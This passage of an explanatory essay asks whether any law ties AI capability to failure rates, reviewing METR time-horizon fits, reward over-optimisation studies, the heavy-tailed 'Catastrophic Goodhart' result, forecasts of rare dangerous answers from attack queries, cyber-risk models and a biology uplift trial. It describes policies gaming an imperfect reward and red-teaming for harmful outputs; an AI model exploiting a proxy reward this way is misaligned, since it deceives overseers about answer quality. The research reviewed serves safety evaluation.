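Marra and colleagues recognise that the proportions of different processes must stay constant. They consider this reasonable for sub-hourly rain because its extremes are nearly always convective. That is a good description of the annual maxima, but the fit also uses cool-season storms, and these help to determine a. The authors suggest a remedy, which is to give each type of storm its own intensity curve, temperature curve and yearly number. For two independent types, the annual maxima would follow

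G(x) = F_c(x)^(n_c) F_s(x)^(n_s)

An analyst could then project a change in the number of thunderstorms directly, though she would need a forecast of that number and enough storms of each type to fit both sets of curves.

Mixing rain types could also explain part of the negative b. In the earlier worked example with two types, the pooled rate was 11.3 percent per degree at the 90th percentile and higher at the 99th. In a TENAX fit, this would appear as a tail that grows heavier with warmth. But the pooled rate fell for rarer amounts, so extrapolating the trend to a 100-year storm would overestimate how much the storm increases with warmth. Thomas and colleagues likewise suspect that b partly reflects shifts from stratiform to convective rain, and say that one parameter may be too simple to represent them.

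They also tested whether W stays constant by fitting it separately to the two halves of each record with at least 20 complete years, once with b free and once with b set to zero. Depending on the country, 14 to 34 percent of gauges showed a significant difference between the halves in at least one of the two tests, whereas chance would produce only 5 to 10 percent. Changes in instruments may account for some of these failures, although leaving out gauges whose measuring resolution had changed made no noticeable difference. A constant W is a fair approximation at most gauges over a few decades, but the assumption fails too often to count as a law.

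Humidity could also change the intensity curve. Marra and colleagues found that air temperature and dew point worked equally well at the Swiss stations, but the two could diverge if the air over land becomes drier. At the rate van der Drift and O'Gorman found in their simulations, 2 °C of warming would increase intensity by about 9 percent instead of 15 if relative humidity fell by three percentage points, although the European observations described earlier suggest the opposite.

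Climate models with grids fine enough to simulate thunderstorms allow a more direct test, because they also produce rain for a warmer climate. In *Future sub-daily extreme precipitation*, Vohnicky, Akbary and colleagues (2025) set up such a test for north-eastern Italy. They fit TENAX to the rain these models simulate for 1996–2005, use only the changes in wet-day temperatures to project rain for 2090–2099, and compare the projection with the rain the models simulate for those years. Their conference abstract gives no results.

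Dallan (2024) uses fine-scale simulations to project that short-duration extremes over the Alps will increase more for longer return periods, and attributes a crucial role to changes in atmospheric dynamics. With a fixed shape, TENAX gives the opposite pattern at Aadorf, where the projected increase falls from 22.5 percent for the 10-year amount to 19 percent for the 100-year amount. A negative b would bring TENAX closer to the simulations, but if the dynamics at a given temperature change, the size of that change cannot be estimated from today's storms.

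## Does any known law tie an AI system's capability to how often it fails?

None of the main candidates ties an AI system's capability to its failure rate the way the Clausius–Clapeyron (CC) relation ties temperature to heavy rain. The simplest, a constant chance of failure for each minute of a task, fits the measurements only roughly. Researchers have also fitted curves for what happens when developers train a system too hard on an imperfect measure of quality. These fit well, but their coefficients change from one setting to the next. Other research shows that errors become more random on longer tasks, but gives no general rate. Greater capability also tends to reduce failures on a given task, whereas warming tends to make heavy rain heavier.

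### Five tests

The Clausius–Clapeyron relation gives hydrologists five things that a trend fitted to rainfall records cannot. Any law connecting an AI system's capability with its failures could be checked for the same five. This list is based on the rainfall case and is not an established standard in AI research.

1. A derivation independent of the damage record. Clapeyron and Clausius reasoned about a heat engine and used no rainfall data.
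2. A known sign. Warming always raises the saturation vapour pressure.
3. A coefficient with units. The increase is 6 to 7 percent per degree Celsius at ordinary temperatures.
4. Validity across cases. The same formula applies over Texas, Switzerland and the tropical oceans.
5. Known conditions of failure. Rain can depart from the CC rate when relative humidity, updraughts or precipitation efficiency change.

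The CC relation passes the first four tests for vapour but not for rain. A law for AI could therefore be useful without predicting failures exactly, as long as it determined one contribution to them as firmly as the CC relation determines moisture.

The best-known quantitative laws in AI concern training loss. A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word), and the loss measures how badly it predicts. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, summarise the usual finding as

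L(N) ∝ N^(−α)

where L is the loss and N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the model. Similar laws hold for the amount of training data and computing power. With an illustrative α of 0.1, doubling the number of parameters would lower the loss by 6.7 percent.

These scaling laws have a sign and a coefficient, but they predict average error over text, not the chance that a system will delete the wrong file. They provide no equation linking the two, comparable to one that relates water vapour to rainfall.

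### A constant chance of failure per minute

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, times skilled people on software tasks and then runs AI agents on the same tasks. An agent is a language model that uses tools to work through a task in many steps. METR measures each agent's 50 percent time horizon, which is how long skilled people take on tasks that the agent has a 50 percent chance of completing.

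Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute that a person would need for the task. If λ is this failure rate, the probability of completing a task of length t is

S(t) = exp(−λt)

This has the same form as the law of radioactive decay, with the 50 percent time horizon as the agent's half-life. Ord reasons that a long task is a chain of smaller ones, any of which can end the attempt. If an agent gets through each one-minute step with probability 99 percent, it completes a one-hour task 55 percent of the time and a two-hour task 30 percent of the time.

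Setting S(t) to 0.5 and 0.8 gives the two horizons that METR reports:

T₅₀ = ln(2)/λ and T₈₀ = ln(1.25)/λ

so T₈₀/T₅₀ = 0.223/0.693 = 0.322

The failure rate cancels out of the ratio between the two horizons, so every agent, however capable, should have an 80 percent horizon about a third as long as its 50 percent horizon. This is a real prediction because calculating the ratio, 0.322, requires no fitting.

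Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early 2025 model from Anthropic, had a 50 percent horizon of 59 minutes. The formula predicts an 80 percent horizon of 19 minutes, and METR estimated 15, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. The fit was much worse for Claude Opus 4.5, released later that year. METR's announcement, quoted in *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins*, gave a 50 percent horizon of 289 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of 27 minutes, while the formula predicts 93 minutes for the latter. In its original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR had already found 80 percent horizons four to six times shorter than 50 percent ones, whereas a constant failure rate implies a factor of 3.1.

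The gap between 93 and 27 minutes is uncertain. The 95 percent interval for Opus 4.5's 50 percent horizon ran from 109 to 1,225 minutes. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a mistake that had made all the fitted success curves too shallow, which lowered the 80 percent horizons and raised the 50 percent horizons of strong models. Even after METR corrected it, other reasonable curves lowered recent models' 50 percent horizons by up to 35 percent and raised their 80 percent horizons by up to 100 percent. If both maximum changes applied to Opus 4.5, its 50 percent horizon would be 188 minutes and its 80 percent horizon 54 minutes, a ratio of 0.29.

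Errors in the human times also push the 80 percent horizon down. METR estimates that a single person's time often differs from a task's true length by a factor of two or three. METR has since enlarged its collection from 170 to 228 tasks, and the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). A ratio should not combine horizons from the two collections.

Hamilton (2026) dropped the assumption of a constant rate and fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, the type of distribution that TENAX uses for storm peaks:

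S(t) = exp[−(t/s)^κ]

Here s sets the length of task the agent can handle. The failure rate is constant if the shape κ is 1, falls as the task goes on if κ is below 1, and rises if κ is above 1. Hamilton found κ below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for people. κ was not clearly related to model size. Better models had a lower failure rate overall, but the rate did not fall faster within a task.

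In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord accepted this result and dropped the assumption of a constant hazard rate. With a shape parameter of 0.6, the ratio of the two horizons is 0.322^(1/0.6), or 0.15. Producing Opus 4.5's ratio would require a shape of about 0.48, but its fitted shape was similar to that of other models. This puzzled Ord, who suspected noise.

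The curves differ most at high success rates. For an agent with a 50 percent horizon of five hours, a constant rate gives a 99 percent horizon of about 4 minutes, but a Weibull curve with a shape of 0.6 gives about 16 seconds. METR uses a third curve, a logistic function of the logarithm of task length. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve fitted better for seven models and the logistic for seven others. According to Ord, the Weibull's 99 percent horizon is a twentieth of the logistic's, and the data are not sufficient to show which is right.

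### Different tasks, different failure rates

Hamilton takes the falling failure rate to suggest that an agent that has survived the first hour is less likely to fail in the second. The rate could also fall because the data mix easy and hard tasks, much as mixing rain types can make rainfall appear to intensify faster than the Clausius–Clapeyron rate.

Suppose an agent has a half-life of 1 hour on half of the tasks and 20 hours on the other half, with a constant failure rate on each. Across all tasks, its 50 percent horizon is 194 minutes and its 80 percent horizon is 41 minutes. The ratio of the second to the first is 0.21, instead of the 0.322 that a single constant failure rate would give, although the failure rate never changes within any task. The agent fails most hard tasks longer than an hour, so its successes on longer tasks are mostly on easy ones. Ord mentioned this possibility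 in a footnote to his first paper.

The time a task takes people leaves out much of what determines whether an AI agent succeeds at it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a 50 percent horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, and failed every time on another third. If every run had a 50 percent chance of success, six runs would all have the same result on only about 3 percent of tasks.

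Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that no logistic or Weibull curve of this kind can rule out a failure rate that rises within each task. Repeated runs of the same task provide extra information. If a task of length t has a constant failure rate λ, two independent runs both succeed with probability exp(−2λt), the same probability that one run succeeds on a task twice as long. This equality still holds when averaged over easy and hard tasks, provided the mix is the same at every length. The single task that matches the two runs' joint success probability is more than twice as long if the failure rate falls within tasks, and less than twice as long if it rises.

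Zhao applied this test to METR's data and found no significant evidence of a falling rate for any model. In the older data set, the results pointed to a rising rate for all five leading models. In the newer data set, the results depended on how METR had obtained the human times. When Zhao used only tasks that people had completed under timed conditions, none of the ten leading models showed a significantly rising rate.

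The method also assumes that runs are independent, and the data are not enough to confirm this. Even a clear result could be explained another way, because difficulty for an agent may grow faster than the time a human needs. The paper is a preprint by a single author who relied on AI assistants for much of the mathematics, so it needs checking. It is still a good reason not to treat Hamilton's shapes as a property of how agents work. An experiment that gave agents shorter and longer versions of the same task would be more informative than fitting another curve to METR's data.

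### Training on an imperfect reward

Developers often train language models on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict which they would prefer. The developers then adjust the language model, called the policy, so that the reward model scores its answers highly. The score is only a proxy for quality, and if developers optimise too strongly for it, it keeps rising while the answers get worse. Researchers call this over-optimisation, an example of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

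Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements are expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of humans and called its score the "gold" reward. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on labels from the larger model. Then they optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked the gold reward.

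They used two methods. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy itself, while best-of-n sampling generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. For both, they measured how far the policy had moved from its starting point by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. With d as the square root of this divergence, the gold reward R followed

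R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling

R = d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning

α describes the early gain, and β describes how quickly over-optimisation cancels it. Under best-of-n sampling, the gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β). If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the peak is a gold reward of 1.0, reached by generating about 150 answers and picking the one with the highest proxy score. With 60,000 answers, the gold reward falls to 0.66. If a better reward model halved β, the peak would move to about 24 million answers.

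Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve using samples of up to 1,000 answers, and the curve then correctly predicted the results for samples of up to 60,000. Its coefficients also changed smoothly with the size of the proxy reward model, which made it possible to predict the curve's peak for different sizes.

The size of the policy mattered much less. A policy with 6 billion parameters started with better answers than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation. But the gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. If policy size stands for capability, capability had almost no effect on over-optimisation. Two sizes are too few to establish a law, and both models are small and old by current standards. Still, the result suggests that the quality of the judge can matter more than the capability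 of the system it judges.

Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to reach the same amount of optimisation. A rate per unit of divergence for one method is therefore of little use for another, and Gao and colleagues advise against using the divergence to compare them. Hydrologists face a similar problem when choosing which temperature to use.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found similar curves for methods that train the policy on preferences without a separate reward model. Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning fitted well, but the quadratic in d they had used for best-of-n sampling fitted about equally well. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) still treats developing accurate scaling laws as a goal, and notes that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for the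 amount of preference data.

### When the error has a heavy tail

The fitted curves do not explain why over-optimisation occurs. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, approached it mathematically. They write the proxy reward as

U = V + X

where V is the true value of an answer and X is the reward model's error. Developers commonly subtract a penalty proportional to the KL divergence, so that the policy stays close to the original model. Kwa and colleagues asked whether this keeps V high, and found that the answer depends on the tail of X.

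A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of very large values falls more slowly than any exponential curve, as in a GEV distribution with a positive shape parameter. If the error has such a tail and V does not, a policy can get an arbitrarily high average reward with almost no KL divergence from the original model, even though its answers are on average no better than that model's.

If reward errors have a heavy tail, a policy can raise its average reward with little KL penalty by very occasionally giving a hugely overrated answer. Suppose the probability of an error larger than t is 1/t². A policy that produces such errors with probability 10/t raises its average reward by about 10 or more. At t = 1,000, this means one answer in 100 and a KL divergence of about 0.08. At t = 1,000,000, it means one answer in 100,000 and a divergence of about 0.00015, for the same gain. With an exponential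 tail, exp(−t), the divergence would be about 10 in both cases, so the penalty would still matter.

Kwa and colleagues also proved a reassuring result for light tails. If V and X are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, weakening the penalty makes the average of V grow without limit. They then examined two open reward models. Most of the scores looked approximately normal, which suggests light-tailed error, although the result for one model on random text was ambiguous. They also searched for text that would wrongly get a very high score from one of the models. Using the best example in 1 percent of answers would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of more than 13.

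Light tails alone do not make over-optimisation safe. Gao and colleagues show that if the true reward and the error are independent and normally distributed, the true reward should keep rising with the proxy, but more slowly. If the two have equal variance, the true reward should rise half as much as the proxy. But in their experiments, the gold reward eventually fell. Either the error had a different distribution or it depended on the true reward, and Kwa and colleagues think that independence probably fails in practice.

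The heavy-tail theorem of Kwa and colleagues does not assume this independence, but it shows only that harmful policies exist, and training might not find them. The researchers consider it more likely that reward and divergence would both keep growing, which could still produce good answers.

### More random errors on longer tasks

Hägele and colleagues studied the kind of error instead of its frequency. If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, its error is systematic. If it gives a different answer each time, its error is random. They separate the two with a standard formula from statistics:

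error = bias² + variance

They call variance divided by total error the "error-incoherence". It is 0 if all errors are systematic and 1 if all are random.

The study tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models and the Qwen3 family, all from the first half of 2025, and usually collected at least 30 answers to each question. The tasks included science questions, general knowledge, repairs to real software and questions about AI safety. In every setting, errors were more random when the models reasoned for longer or took more actions.

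Longer reasoning often means a harder question, so Hägele and colleagues also compared answers to the same question, splitting them at the median reasoning length. Accuracy was similar in the two groups, but the errors in the longer answers were considerably more random. Differences between questions therefore cannot fully explain the link between length and randomness. But the comparison does not show that length itself causes the randomness, since a model may reason for longer when it is already confused.

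Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on questions at every difficulty level, and improved fastest on the hardest. Their remaining errors became less random on easy questions and somewhat more random on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy.

Error-incoherence, the random share of a model's error, can rise while total error falls, so an increase in it need not mean more failures. Suppose that a larger model reduces bias² from 0.30 to 0.10 and variance from 0.20 to 0.15. Its total error halves, from 0.50 to 0.25, but the random share rises from 40 to 60 percent. Something like this happened when Hägele and colleagues trained small models to imitate a simple optimisation procedure. As the models grew, bias fell faster than variance, but this change was not visible in the training loss, which fell along a clean power law.

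Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI may resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This conclusion goes beyond their experiments, which mostly used tasks with a correct answer and a training objective that they believe matched it reasonably well. They expect bias to dominate as models improve if the objective is wrong. The over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues measured involves a wrong objective, so the two lines of research do not contradict each other.

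Random errors are also easier to reduce than systematic ones. When Hägele and colleagues averaged groups of up to 32 answers from one model, variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while bias stayed the same. An agent cannot average actions it has already taken, such as sending an email or deleting a file.

### How the candidates score

| Test | Constant failure rate | Reward over-optimisation | Error-incoherence |
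|---|---|---|---|
| Derivation independent of the damage record | For the form of the curve, but not for the rate | For the theorem, but not for the fitted curves | No |
| Known sign | Yes, on a fixed task | Gain, then loss, as optimisation increases; little effect of policy size | Rises with reasoning length; varies with model size |
| Coefficient with units | Failures per human-minute, estimated for each model | α and β, estimated for each setting | No common value |
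| Validity across cases | Poor, since tasks of equal length differ greatly | Similar curves for several methods, with different coefficients | Same trend with length in every setting tested |
| Known conditions of failure | Partly: recovery from mistakes and mixed difficulty | In theory: heavy-tailed or dependent error | Mostly unknown |

The constant failure rate comes closest to the CC relation in form, because a simple argument gives a number, 0.322, before anyone examines the data. But METR calculates the time horizon, the law's measure of capability, from the same successes and failures that the law should explain. A hydrologist would face the same circularity if she had to infer the temperature from her rain gauge.

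Model size and computing power avoid the circularity, since developers know both before they test a system, but neither has a stable connection with failure. Among the Qwen3 models, the benefit of size varied with question difficulty, and in the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the policy model's size hardly affected over-optimisation.

The theorem on heavy tails comes closest to a derived law, but it contains no term for capability. It gives the conditions under which a certain kind of failure is possible, but not how much more likely that failure becomes as a system improves. Applying it also requires knowing the far tail of the error distribution, which is as hard to estimate from a sample of scores as the shape parameter is from 50 annual maxima.

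### The same task and a longer one

If the Weibull curve is right and its shape stays constant as models improve, the probability of failing a task of length t is

F = 1 − 2^[−(t/T₅₀)^κ]

For a one-hour task, this gives:

| 50 percent time horizon | Failures with κ = 1 | Failures with κ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 29% | 37% |
| 4 hours | 16% | 26% |
| 8 hours | 8% | 18% |

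Once failures are rare, each doubling of the time horizon multiplies their probability by 2^(−κ), where κ is the shape parameter. This cuts the probability by 50 percent if the failure rate is constant (κ = 1) and by 34 percent if κ = 0.6. It is the closest thing to a scaling rate in the time horizon data. As with rainfall, the uncertainty compounds. After ten doublings, failures would be about 1,000 times rarer if κ = 1 but only 64 times rarer if κ = 0.6.

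Even the direction of the relation may not hold from one model to the next. When METR announced its results for Opus 4.5, the model had the longest 50 percent horizon METR had published, but its 80 percent horizon was 27 minutes, slightly shorter than the 32 minutes of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Opus 4.5 was therefore no more reliable than the earlier model on tasks of about half an hour, although the difference is well within the noise.

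People also tend to give a more capable system longer tasks. If they double the task length each time the horizon doubles, t/T₅₀ stays the same and so does the failure rate. A user who moves from one-hour tasks with a one-hour horizon to eight-hour tasks with an eight-hour horizon still sees half the tasks fail, but each failure now wastes eight hours of work instead of one.

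## Can a gain in AI capability be converted into expected harm?

Researchers have built models that convert an AI system's benchmark scores into expected harm in dollars a year. These models multiply several factors together, but they rely on expert judgement for AI's effect on each factor. In the largest public trial of one such effect, novices with AI help completed a sequence of laboratory tasks no more often than novices without it, although forecasters had expected them to succeed about twice as often. Another method uses extreme value theory to forecast rare dangerous answers from small tests. It works fairly well, but it extrapolates to more queries, not to more capable systems.

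### From a small test to a large deployment

A developer might test a language model on a thousand queries before releasing it to users who send billions a day. If the model gives a dangerous answer to one query in a million, the test will almost certainly miss it. The engineer in the first section had the same problem when she had to estimate a 1-in-100-year storm from 50 years of rainfall data. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) applies the theory she used.

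A language model's output is partly random, so the model may refuse a query 999 times and then give a dangerous answer. Jones and colleagues call the long-run share of dangerous answers the query's elicitation probability, p. A test with no failures still contains information about how near the model came to failing, much as a rain gauge records heavy storms that caused no flood.

They convert each probability into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. They then assume that the highest scores follow the tail of a Gumbel distribution, the GEV distribution with a shape of zero. In that tail, the share S of queries that score above ψ satisfies

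ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

where a is negative. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting S to 1/n and solving for ψ gives the score that one query in n exceeds. Converted back into a probability, it becomes

−ln p(n) = C n^(−k)

with k = −1/a and C = exp(b/a).

Suppose that 1 in 100 test queries has an elicitation probability p above 1 in a million, and 1 in 1,000 has one above 1 in 10,000. Then −ln p falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. Under the formula, it falls by another third each time the number of queries grows tenfold. The riskiest query in 10,000 would have a probability of about 0.2 percent, the riskiest in 100,000 about 1.7 percent, and the riskiest in a million about 6.5 percent.

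Many low-risk queries can also add up. The chance that at least one of n answers is dangerous is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

If 100,000 queries each have a probability of 1 in 100,000, this chance is 63 percent.

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They measured how likely several Claude models were to give one specific harmful answer to each query, then used 100 to 1,000 of the queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. When they extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tested, 72 percent were.

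The Gumbel method's average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of 50. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones, was off by a factor of 250 and underestimated the risk 72 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the Gumbel method. Nearly three quarters of the Gumbel forecasts were within one order of magnitude. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the rest must have missed by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so even these misses were small in absolute terms.

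A harder test counted a query as successful if the answer contained useful instructions, whatever the wording. In 75 percent of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

The largest deployment in these experiments was about a thousand times the size of the test, whereas extrapolating from a thousand queries to a billion spans a factor of a million. Jones and colleagues also assume that the test queries and the real ones come from the same distribution. This is another form of stationarity, and it no longer holds if attackers learn from their failures or people start using the model for new purposes.

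In this method, n corresponds to the return period, not temperature. The formula describes how the worst case grows as one model answers more queries, and it has no term for the model's capability. An analyst could let C and k depend on capability, as hydrologists let μ and σ depend on temperature, but would first need fits for many models on the same queries. Jones and colleagues compared four models in their main test, two of which had not yet been trained to act as assistants. With so few models, the effects of that training would be hard to separate from those of capability.

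The attacker's capability does matter in one of their experiments. They compared a stronger model that wrote attack queries with a weaker one that could write 10 to 100 times as many for the same money. In one example, the stronger model's best query improved faster as the number of queries grew, but ten times as many queries from the weaker model still worked better. The forecasts picked the better option 63 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for always choosing the option that won more often. An attacker can therefore sometimes make up for lower capability with more attempts, so a calculation of harm needs to include both.

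### Actors, attempts, success and damage

Risk analysts in other industries break an accident into steps and estimate each one. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, did this for nine kinds of cyberattack. The project was led by SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management. In each model, the expected harm in a year is

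H = N × A × P × D

where N is the number of attackers, A the number of attempts each makes in a year, P the chance that an attempt succeeds, and D the damage from a success.

Like O'Gorman's equation for heavy rain, this splits one outcome into factors that an analyst can study separately. A change in AI capability can affect all four factors. It may attract new attackers, let each attacker attempt more attacks, make attacks succeed more often, or give access to more valuable targets.

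The most detailed example concerns ransomware, software that encrypts a victim's files until the victim pays. Teams of about ten skilled criminals attack firms with 75 to 250 employees, stealing data as well as encrypting it. The table multiplies the most likely values of the factors. Murray and colleagues do the same for the case without AI, rounding the damage to $0.8 million, and get a total of $102 million a year.

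| Factor | Without AI | AI of late 2025 | AI that solves the benchmarks | Main basis of the figure without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 10 | 12 | 18 | Industry reports and assumed shares |
| Attempts per team per year | 200 | 215 | 250 | Three rough estimates |
| Chance of success | 6.4% | 11.0% | 14.1% | Judgement about nine steps |
| Damage per success | $0.82m | $0.91m | $0.95m | Surveys of victims |
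| Expected harm per year | $104m | $258m | $590m | Product of the factors |

An attempt has to pass nine uncertain steps, from breaking into the network to encrypting the files. The AI of late 2025 raises the chance of success at any one step by at most about 22 percent, but it raises the chance of passing all nine by 71 percent. On a logarithmic scale, this accounts for more than half of the increase in expected harm.

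Even the figures without AI depend heavily on assumptions. To reach ten teams, Murray and colleagues start with an assumed 700 groups and individuals who rent ransomware. They take about 200 of these to be skilled teams, then narrow the number by the size of firm attacked, the use of both theft and encryption, and the method of entry. Varying the number of teams across their plausible range of 1 to 40, with the other factors fixed, moves expected harm from about $10 million to more than $400 million a year. They chose 200 for the number of attempts, after estimating 150 from staff time, 350 from past successes and 400 from how often a team needs a payout to stay together.

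As a check, they scaled the model's ransom income up to all of the roughly 3,000 ransomware criminals and got about $600 million a year, reasonably close to a published estimate of $813 million for global ransom payments in 2024. This makes the model's total without AI more believable, but an overestimate of attempts offset by an underestimate of the chance of success would give the same income. The check also cannot test the model's estimate of AI's effect.

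Murray and colleagues' full simulation draws each factor from a range of values. In 90 percent of the results, the total lay between $9 million and $1.7 billion a year for the AI of late 2025, and between $30 million and $2.9 billion a year for AI that solves the benchmarks. The two ranges largely overlap. The most likely totals, $103 million and $196 million, are well below the products in the table because the values drawn for several steps have a long tail of low success probabilities.

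Expected harm also leaves out much of what an extreme value model would provide. An average loss of $100 million a year could mean a hundred attacks of $1 million every year or one attack of $10 billion a century. An insurer or government might care most about the $10 billion attack, as the engineer cares most about the rare storm. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that damage per attack probably has a heavy tail, but their method does not model that tail separately.

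### How a benchmark score changes the estimate

In these models, the covariate is the hardest benchmark task that an AI system can solve. Murray and colleagues used Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, a set of 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to find them. For each factor, they told an expert the hardest task the AI could solve and asked how large the factor would be if attackers had that AI.

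*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a direct mapping from capability to risk as desirable, but relies on expert estimates, as the nuclear industry does. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that no objectively verifiable data link benchmark scores to the factors. Some of the links are weak even in principle. For example, they tied ransom size to Cybench because its cryptography puzzles may reflect how well an attacker can encrypt files, but noted that ransom size probably has little to do with either of the benchmarks they used.

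Nine cybersecurity experts estimated AI's effect in the ransomware scenario. For the other eight scenarios, the team asked a language model to answer as five different experts. The AI-adjusted values in the ransomware table also come from these simulated experts rather than the nine human ones. On average, the simulated experts' estimates were within 6 percent of the human estimates for probabilities, but up to 70 percent lower for quantities such as the number of attackers. The human estimates implied a much larger increase in total harm, in some comparisons by more than a factor of ten.

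The simulated experts sometimes estimated a smaller effect for an AI that could solve a harder task, even though they knew it could solve all the easier ones. In two of the nine scenarios, expected harm fell when attackers gained access to current AI. Murray and colleagues give two reasons. The simulated experts thought that AI tools might slow down or mislead skilled attackers, and they often gave narrower ranges than the original estimates, which removed high values and lowered the average. The narrower ranges are a flaw in the estimation and aren't evidence about attackers.

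*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), an earlier pilot study, examined a single step more closely. The researchers asked a small panel of experts how likely a criminal group was to create and deploy malware successfully, and gave them a starting value of 25 percent without AI. The experts estimated 30 to 35 percent with the models of the time, and 40 to 65 percent with a model that could solve the hardest Cybench tasks.

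These answers imply a scaling rate. The models of the time could solve most Cybench tasks that had taken the fastest human team up to about half an hour, and the hardest task shown to the panel had taken five and a half hours. Between these two points, the estimated chance of success rises by 4 to 26 percent for each doubling of the human solving time. This rate measures the panel's beliefs. Seven experts answered all the questions, with 15 minutes for each task, and the team excluded the answers of two people who had misunderstood the question.

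Both studies also assume that attackers have full access to the AI's abilities. The nine-scenario study holds defences fixed as well. If defenders use the same AI to find and repair flaws first, P could fall as capability rises. An analyst could add factors for access and defence, but would need estimates for those too.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

A randomized trial can measure one of these factors directly, by comparing how often people succeed with and without AI. The best evidence of this kind comes from biology. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave them up to 39 four-hour laboratory sessions over eight weeks. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use leading language models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet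 only. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests.

The participants attempted five tasks that together modelled the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had no instructor, no protocols and no list of the right materials. The main measure was how many completed the three core tasks.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
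| Assumed when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.1 |
| Forecast by experts and superforecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% | 2.3 |
| Observed | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 0.8 |

The experts and the superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) greatly overestimated success in the AI group. If 27 percent of people with AI could complete the core tasks, about 21 of the 77 should have done so, and a result as low as 4 would be extremely unlikely. The forecast that the success rate would be 2.3 times as high with AI as without it is harder to reject. With only nine successes in total, the 95 percent interval for that ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes 2.3. A risk model based on the forecasts would have overstated the probability of success by a factor of 1.8 without AI and about five with it, but much of the difference between those two errors may be due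 to chance.

Other results suggest a modest benefit. In cell culture, 69 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the others, and the AI group finished about six days earlier. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps tracked across the four main tasks. Hong and colleagues combined the results from all the tasks using a statistical model they chose after the trial. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent range of 0.74 to 2.62.

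The models that participants used had outscored experts on several biology benchmarks. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices could not recognise wrong answers or did not know what to ask next. In the DNA assembly task, the models often gave incorrect sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching. Participants who used the models more were not clearly more successful. High benchmark scores therefore did not lead to similarly large gains for these users. The cyber risk models rely on experts to estimate this kind of conversion.

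The trial tested only one level of AI capability, that of models from mid-2025. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case, since newer models and tools may help more and novices may learn to use them better. Estimating how the effect changes with capability would require repeating the experiment with weaker and stronger models. If AI doubled the success rate from 6.6 to 13.2 percent, a trial would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. Measuring how much that benefit grows from one model to the next would take even more people.

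### Two OpenAI models and no slope

Testing AI agents is cheaper than testing people because researchers can repeat the same task many times. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) places agents in simulated computer networks and gives them a goal, such as finding a protected piece of data. In 2026 it also examined whether agents attacked targets outside their assigned task.

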